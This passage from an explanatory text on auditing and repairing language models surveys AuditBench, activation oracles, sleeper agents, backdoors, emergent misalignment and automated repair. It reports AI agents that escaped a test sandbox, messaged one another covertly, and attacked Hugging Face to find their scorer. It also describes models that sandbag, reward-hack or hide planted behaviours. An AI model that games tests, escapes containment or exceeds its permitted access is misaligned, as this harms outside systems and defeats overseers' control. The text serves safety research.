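The agent can therefore make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who received the same list would have to check every entry, much as an analyst has to work through AURORA's list of suspicious lines. A real auditor also doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but they probably overstate how often a similar audit of an ordinary model would give a clear answer.

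Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool to chat. They ran each configuration 16 times on each of the 56 models, for 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in total.

### Varied prompts work best

The agent did best with three black-box tools in which a second AI model writes the prompts. The agent can suggest what to explore, and the second model then writes 20 or 100 varied prompts. The tool returns all of them with the audited model's responses.

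| What the agent can use | What it must be able to control | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Messages and standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied prefilling | Also the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and varied user sampling | Also whose turn the model writes | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied text completion | Also the format of the whole input | 58.0% |

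*User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. *Text completion* gives the model plain text to continue, without the markers that normally separate speakers in a chat.

Two similar techniques had failed on the replicated contest model, although it was also based on Llama 3.3 70B. That model had learned concealment by a different method, and its auditors were looking for an objective, not just a behaviour. How well these tools work therefore seems to depend a lot on how developers trained the model and what the auditor wants to know.

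Another black-box tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations. Overall, the agent succeeded about as often as with chat alone, but it found different behaviours. Petri helped with behaviours that develop over several messages, such as growing enthusiasm, but its standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

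The five white-box configurations gave mixed results, and none did as well overall as the three tools that generated varied prompts. One used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as interpretable features. Another used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations partway through the model into the words the model would predict if it stopped computing there. Two others used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model is writing. One of these added the difference between the model's activations on an honest answer and on a dishonest one. The last configuration used activation oracles.

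These averages hide large differences between the models. Document-trained models were easier to audit than transcript-trained ones, and KTO made both kinds harder to audit. On models with both transcript training and KTO, the agent often did worse with an added tool than with chat alone. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real model would acquire a hidden behaviour, so an average over all 56 may not be a good guide to any particular audit.

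### Asking a model about another model's activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs by training an add-on for a copy of the model they wanted to examine.

The question to the oracle contains placeholders, one for each set of activations. Let h be the oracle's own activations at a placeholder, and v the activations from the other model. Near the start of its computation, the oracle replaces h with

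h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, for example, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This keeps the direction of v, which carries the information, and prevents large activations from overwhelming the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's standing instructions, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that the activations came from. All the activations came from ordinary models, not altered ones.

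They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One set of models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Across three such tests, the oracles beat every earlier white-box method, and they matched or beat the best black-box method on two.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. If so, an auditor who can already read the conversation learns nothing new.

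### The model that opposed AI regulation

The best-known white-box result in AuditBench concerns the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, in the version trained on documents and on edited conversations. The agent never found the behaviour using ordinary chat, but it did in 14 of 16 audits when given descriptions from an activation oracle. The announcement reported this as 88% with the oracle against 0% with chat.

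The activations came from 50 general prompts, such as questions about what the model might be hiding. These prompts did not mention regulation, so reconstructing their text would not have revealed the behaviour. The oracle must have detected a change that training had made in the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe in more detail how a sparse autoencoder led the agent to the same behaviour. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. This led the agent to question the model about AI policy with ordinary prompts, which confirmed that it was biased against regulation of AI but not of other things. This worked in only three of 16 audits.

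The 14 successes with the oracle are only limited evidence of the value of access to activations. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop and adjust their tools, so the tools may suit it unusually well. The agent also did even better with varied user sampling, which exposed the behaviour in all 16 audits without access to activations.

### The model that praised Anthropic's researchers

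None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. An agent using ordinary chat rarely found the behaviour either, because the model behaves normally unless the user claims to work at Anthropic, and the agent had no particular reason to make that claim.

When the model wrote the user's message under varied user sampling, it often introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, which was the missing detail. The agent then tried the same conversation with users from different AI companies and saw that only those from Anthropic received constant praise. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a document-trained version and all 16 of a transcript-trained one.

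The second result is a little surprising because the training on transcripts adjusted the model to reproduce only the assistant's messages, not the users'. Evidently it still learned enough about the users to imitate them.

With this tool, testers can get ideas for what to test from the system itself, which is rarely possible when debugging a program from outside. This works because a language model can produce text resembling its training conversations. Someone testing the web shop that paid for an order of −1 lamps had no comparable way to get the idea of trying an empty box from the shop's software.

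### When good evidence does not help the agent

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent by giving its output to an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour and asking whether the output would help someone find it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

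One is that the agent doesn't use a good tool enough. It typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, even when its instructions told it to use the tool often. It also used prefilling badly, writing openings the model would probably have chosen anyway. This explains much of the helper model's benefit, since it generates many varied prompts in a single step.

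Some tools' output also misled the agent. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent concentrated on the behaviours in them and missed others it would normally have found through chat.

The agent may also fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model writes programs that pass known tests without solving the general problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are a good clue if you already know about this behavior. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing programs to fit the tests.

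AURORA's users face a similar difficulty with a predicate such as "below 17". A judge who already knows the answer will recognise such a clue much more easily than an investigator who has to work the answer out. Testing only a tool's output can therefore make the tool look more useful than it is.

The gap may shrink with better agents, as the researchers expect. Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator by current standards, and people might use the tools differently. AuditBench measures how much a tool helps this agent, which is not quite the same as how much information the tool provides.

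### Whether the benchmark favours outside tools

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model had its behaviour by holding 50 conversations per model designed to bring it out. Every behaviour in AuditBench is therefore one that suitable prompts can reveal. A fault that appears only under conditions nobody would think to try would have failed this check.

Black-box tools can do much worse on such a fault. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a hidden loyalty. Five fixed black-box techniques never detected it when the auditors did not know whom the model served. AuditBench's success rates might fall that far on other faults, though this result doesn't show that white-box tools would have done better.

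*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a separate set of models with planted biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often in their output (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is the maximum). The pattern was similar when the auditing agent had white-box tools. Models that readily state their bias seem easier to audit in general, so this doesn't necessarily favour either kind of tool.

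The way the tools were designed gives the outside ones a clearer advantage. An agent using varied prompting can give hints and adjust them as it learns. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle returned results from the same 50 prompts every time. The agent could not choose other prompts or ask the oracle its own questions, even though the oracle's main strength is supposed to be that it can answer any question. The comparison might well have turned out differently if the agent could have directed both kinds of tool.

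On the other hand, AuditBench may make internal inspection easier than it would be on a real model. Training a model for one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its activations. A behaviour that develops gradually during general training might leave less obvious traces. These biases have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the study which is larger.

"Black-box" also covers several levels of access here. Ordinary chat gives the agent roughly what most companies offer through their APIs. Text completion requires control over the exact format of the input, which ordinary users often don't have. The increase from 35.5% to 58.0% is therefore also a benefit of deeper access, even though it doesn't involve looking at weights or activations. A tester who can only chat with a model can't assume that the higher figure applies.

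Finally, the agent has to describe what the model does and what triggers it, but doesn't have to explain why, whereas the teams in the contest had to trace one odd behaviour to its root cause. AuditBench mostly tests detection, which black-box testing is also good at in software. Its results are good evidence that varied prompting helps auditors find hidden behaviours, but they provide little evidence about how to locate the part of the model responsible or repair it.

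### Two models, one of them altered

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who’s the Evil Twin?*, made detection easier by letting auditors compare two models. In each of six rounds, one team prepared two similar models, only one of which had an undesired behaviour. The other team had to identify that model and the behaviour, sometimes with hints.

An inside method did very well in the first two rounds, which used small image classifiers. In one round, the altered classifier labelled any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The auditors used the classifier's internals to calculate which slight change to each image would increase its error most, then compared how the two classifiers performed on the changed images. This identified the altered classifier in 82% of cases, and in all of them once a hint had directed the auditors to trucks. But the method never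 revealed that the red triangle triggered the fault.

Internal tools were less useful in the rounds with language models. In one round, the altered model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. Its files contained an add-on that the other model lacked, so the auditors could tell at once that someone had modified it, but not what the modification did. Most of their other internal methods gave weak signals or none. The auditors learned more from a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, because the altered model tended to give these stories happy endings.

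The paper is inconsistent about how well this worked. According to its results section, the auditors found no successful strategy in this round, but its discussion describes the same kind of prompt as remarkably effective. Each language-model behaviour was also tested in only one round, on models much smaller than those in AuditBench. The study still supports AuditBench's finding that a good idea of what to ask can help more than an internal signal that nobody can interpret.

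### When the fault is a missing ability

In the UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the fault was harder to see from outside. Some models deliberately performed below their ability, and the auditors had to work out which ones. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the auditors could not identify these models correctly with black-box access alone.

What the auditor can observe helps explain that result. A model that flatters Anthropic's researchers does something unusual, which a good prompt can expose. A model that underperforms on purpose gives a wrong answer, but so does a model that doesn't know the right one. More prompts of the same kind may only produce more wrong answers, which fit both explanations equally well.

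## Whether locating a fault in a neural network helps to repair it

After an auditor finds a hidden behaviour in a model, the developer still has to remove it. Fixing the software fault in mruby took one added check. Programmers split a program into parts with separate jobs, so a developer can usually fix a fault by changing one or a few lines without affecting much else.

Nobody designed the parts of a language model in this way. The model computes each word in a series of layers, and almost every weight in a layer takes part in computing every word, whatever the text is about. The weights that help it recall the Eiffel Tower's location also help with other things, so correcting one answer may spoil others. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a method for editing facts, states that the weights that matter most for recall "do not store facts in isolation".

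Researchers can still measure which parts of a model matter most for a particular answer. Some well-known editing methods started from the seemingly reasonable assumption that these are also the best parts to edit.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a neural network helps to edit it. They used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could state correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, an existing technique.

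In one of their examples, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run, but at one word and a few neighbouring layers they put back the numbers from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those numbers must have carried information about the answer. The size of the effect is

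tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

so restoring the probability to 0.5 would give an effect of (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54.

For the edits, they mainly used ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one layer to make the model give a new answer. The new answers were false, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden, because a false answer makes it easy to see whether an edit worked. If p is the probability of the false answer, then

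rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

and a perfect edit scores 1. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and compared the scores with the tracing effects at the same layers.

If the location mattered, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was largest. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from each kind of information.

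| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The contrast is a little less stark than these percentages suggest. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's lower score. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points, so knowing where a fact was stored helped little, even with erasing it.

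They suggest that a model builds up an answer gradually over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could, in their view, store a given fact, though only some happen to. They admit this would be surprising, because swapping a model's layers badly damages it. They also think finding information and choosing where to edit are different problems. Tracing shows where information is during a run, but a developer wants to know where a change would have the most effect.

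### Later tests of the link

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), which chooses layers by a different method, reports that follow-up work has mostly supported this result. Tracing can also give unstable answers. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. A developer who traced only one wording would have had no good reason to trust the layer it pointed to.

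The link is stronger in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing almost perfectly predicted which layers were best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked well at many layers where tracing found little.

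*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles both images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. The gain was under half a point on three of those four. The last layers may also be a weak baseline, since the last layer was the worst place to edit in GPT-J.

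### Changing an answer or removing what is stored

A rewrite score measures whether an edit changed the model's answer. A high score doesn't show that the fault is gone, just as a patch that stops a program from crashing doesn't show that the underlying bug is fixed. The old behaviour may still be in the weights and come back under a different prompt.

Researchers on *unlearning* try to remove particular information, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model without training a new one. Some of their methods first locate the weights that store the information and then change only those. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which unlearning worked as well on randomly chosen regions of the model as on the located ones. Either the location doesn't matter, or the methods for finding it gave the wrong location.

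To tell these apart, someone has to know where the information is actually stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They trained two language models on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. While a model was learning about one group, they let only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights change, and each group had its own 5%. They then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove the information about three groups and keep the information about the other three.

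The existing methods for removing the information did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks designed to bring the information back often succeeded. A simple method removed it much more thoroughly when the researchers specified which weights to change, and the result withstood the same kind of attack.

This is the best evidence here that location helps with repair, but it comes from models that store information far more neatly than ordinary ones do. Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% of the weights, and Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work in which largely the same neurons seemed to store different memorised texts. Their experiment shows how much a location would help if the fault had one and the developer could find it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) sensibly uses evidence about location as one input when choosing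 a repair.

### Training on bad car advice

A harmful tendency is harder to locate in a network than a phone number. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Someone who saw only that answer would have little reason to suspect that training on car advice had caused it.

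To find what connects the two, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, and narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They gave both versions of the model 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's pattern to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether that alone made it malicious. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
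3. They subtracted the patterns from the activations of the badly trained models to see whether the malice went away.

Ten features remained. The one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their malicious answers. The rise in this feature's activity alone also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every normal one.

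They think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training texts. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so training GPT-4o on such advice makes it more likely to imitate a villain on other subjects as well.

The second and third steps make this much stronger evidence than a correlation. If the feature had only accompanied the malice, as the garbage collector's activity accompanied the mruby crash, adding it would not have made a normal model malicious. Later work also fits the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona from a model before any bad training and compares its effects with those of random patterns. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active in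 all the models, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the behaviour, could trigger it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before the fault appeared. Most developers investigating an odd answer reported by a user have none of these advantages.

### Whether the repair needed the location

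The OpenAI researchers then further trained the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of malicious answers had fallen to 0.1%. That makes 140 examples, although the researchers report 120 and elsewhere mention 200. All three figures are a tiny fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the fault. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5%.

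This repair did not use the toxic persona feature. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts whichever weights make the good answers more likely, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones they are. Subtracting the feature requires locating it, but leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer would have to subtract it every time the model runs.

The repair did require some idea of the cause. Wang and colleagues knew that bad examples had done the damage, which made good examples an obvious remedy. The field the good examples came from also mattered somewhat, since the model repaired with secure code was afterwards less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original field reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from another field mainly stop its effects from spreading to other subjects. To choose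 the right field, a developer has to know what was in the training data, which is outside-the-box information.

They also tested the models on a broader set of bad behaviours. All of these became less common during the repair, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

### Faults that wait for a cue

A repair can look complete because nobody has tried the right prompt. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this with *sleeper agents*, models that they had trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. (The coding requests that Betley and colleagues later used came from this study.)

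According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then passed the developers' tests but still misbehaved when given the real trigger, much as the JScript patches stopped known scripts but not similar ones.

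Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that triggers can also appear by accident, including during a repair. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then seem fully repaired on the usual test questions, but malicious answers returned when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original coding tasks.

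Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave malicious answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip.

| Insecure code in the training mix | Malicious answers from GPT-4o, usual questions | Malicious answers from GPT-4o, Python format |
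|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

These results don't prove that the repair with secure code left a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues used general conversation for their repair, which would teach a model little about how to behave when a prompt looks like a coding task. Secure code does teach this, so it may well have removed more of the fault. If so, that is another reason to find out which training data caused a problem before choosing a repair.

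The internal feature may be more useful for checking a repair than for making one. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixes of good and bad examples. At low proportions of bad data, they found no malice in the models' answers to their test questions, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code gave malicious answers in the Python format. The two groups used different mixes, so the match is only suggestive, but the feature seems to have been an early sign of a fault that the usual questions missed.

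### Planted faults that nobody can detect

White-box access doesn't guarantee that a tester will find every fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. The person who trains it adds a *backdoor*, a secret way of changing an input to get a different decision. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no feasible computation can distinguish the model containing it from an honestly trained one.

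They prove two results. The first applies to any model and to testers with black-box access. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing, however many inputs they try. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

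The second result covers testers with full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. It applies only to certain methods that learn from *random features*, in which the first stage of the model is chosen at random and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the supposedly random choices.

Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. If those assumptions hold, no white-box test can catch every planted fault in every kind of model. The second result does not show that the hidden behaviours of language models are undetectable, because developers don't train language models in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept.

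A developer may be able to remove a fault that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues examined this possibility in *Oblivious defense in ML models: Backdoor removal without detection* (2025). A simple case shows how such a repair can work.

Suppose a model should compute a function f with the property that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), on whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. An attacker has corrupted the model's answers for 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input is equally likely to be any number, so each answer has a 1% chance of being corrupted. The result is therefore correct at least 98% of the time, even if the model's answer for x is corrupted. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes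 errors even rarer.

The user needs only black-box access and never learns which inputs the attacker corrupted. But the method depends on the user knowing a mathematical property that all correct answers share, and nobody knows such a property for good medical advice or an honest conversation.

### Automated repair of ten failures

Developers mostly have to repair language models by trial and error, and AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair in small open models: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

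The agents worked in teams of five on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. They could read the research literature and one another's results, but each proposed method had to train the model in about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

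and combined the shares by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the matching root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but achieves nothing on a third therefore scores zero.

For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing mostly did well in conversations with Petri, the automated auditor from AuditBench, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

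The variety of benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents could see its score on only one test for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before the repair. The agents had fixed only what the visible test measured, just as a hurried vendor fixes only the exploit it has received.

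Most of the 1,601 proposed methods did not rely on the model's internals. More than half (56%) fine-tuned the model on example answers, and 28% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. But 24% used steering, which does act on the internals, and the methods against jailbreaks often edited the activation pattern that makes a model refuse.

For sycophancy, the winning method did use the model's internals. The agents found the internal pattern associated with telling users what they want to hear, and removed it from a copy of the model as the copy answered. They then trained the original model to give the same answers as the copy, so the finished model needed no steering. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some components forbidden to see which ones mattered.

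| What the agents could use against sycophancy | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from matching a frozen copy, which does not require knowing where the fault is. Steering may account for much of the rest, but the last search also allowed several other techniques, and each row comes from a single search. The location was also rather coarse, because identifying a pattern that occurs with flattery does not show which weights produce it or why the model learned it.

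The repairs had side effects. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected methods that made any of these significantly worse. All ten selected models still became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, a loss that a developer might not accept in a product. With only 200 test questions, the researchers could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

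In a separate week-long experiment, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 failed for the same reason.

The agents could also help train a stronger model than the one they ran on. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised its score on these ten faults to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The agents could change only the training data, so the improvement did not come from internal access.

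All of this depends on having a good test for the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work toward when a failure is new or too rare to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, so that developers become confident in a model that is still faulty. This could happen with the Python-format trigger, because a model can pass every question on a benchmark and still have the fault if none of the questions is similar enough to the data that caused it.

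## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: finding the cause of an attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the researchers in the repair experiments, the two companies didn't know in advance which fault to remove. Nobody had planted this failure, so they also lacked the known answer that the judges of the auditing contest could check a diagnosis against.

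The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability in a program into a working exploit. An agent passes by retrieving a *flag*, secret data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI says it switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they worked their way into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in those systems and login credentials they found exposed online.

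### How two investigations turned out to be one

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

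On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which staff traced to ExploitGym. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. The alert came from separate actions against OpenAI's infrastructure, and those actions had contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's connection to the attack emerged on 20 July, when its staff examined files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They found Hugging Face credentials and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that no longer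 worked.

The matching credentials were weak evidence by themselves, because two unrelated attackers can find the same exposed password. The other two matches are much harder to explain that way. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts all along, and the agents discussed Hugging Face at length in many of them, but apparently nobody had searched them for the company's name.

### What each investigator could see

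Hugging Face had its own system records and also recovered logs that the agents had left on an outside machine. Those logs are grey-box evidence because they show what the attacker's software did but not the model behind it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over five days.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, for an independent analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

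| Investigator | Material | What it could establish | What it could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own records and the agents' logs from an outside machine | What the attacker did, and when | Whose agents they were, and how they came to behave this way |
| OpenAI | Its infrastructure, the agents' transcripts and its training runs | Which models took part, how they got out, and how similar behaviour developed in training | Whether this was the attack that Hugging Face had reported |
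| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another | How the agents worked together, and what reasons they gave | How training produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work |

The Decoder reports that METR wants a root-cause analysis to cover both questions in the last cell. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account for the answers.

### A repair that lasted two days

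OpenAI already had the deepest access of the three before the attack. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, OpenAI missed or did not act on several warnings.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the package server. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and using the server to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

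On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed a credential that many runs had shared. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were on the internet again because they had found a different flaw in the same server.

OpenAI removed the flaw the agents had used, but not whatever made them look for flaws. Microsoft's JScript patches had failed in much the same way. OpenAI had the code, the logs and the agents' written reasoning, but its incident managers did not realise that the messages mattered. White-box access helped little while staff treated the problem as a server fault.

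### What the agents' written reasoning added

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can read this text to see what an agent was apparently trying to do.

From outside, the attack looked like an attempt to steal test answers. The agents searched Hugging Face for material about their test and downloaded private data belonging to a similar test. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass.

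Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how their work would be scored. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of earlier tests, at Hugging Face.

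OpenAI did not use such a scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had calculated. If so, much of the attack resulted from the agents' mistake about the test, which no record of network traffic could have revealed.

Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agents probably didn't simply misunderstand what they were allowed to do, so a clearer rule might have had less effect than one would expect.

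OpenAI's report, published the same day, still says that the agents were trying to find solutions online. The two explanations overlap, since in both the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task, but they call for partly different fixes. Keeping solutions off the internet would not stop an agent from looking for the scorer's code. An accurate description of the scoring might have removed the reason for that search.

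### How far to trust that reading

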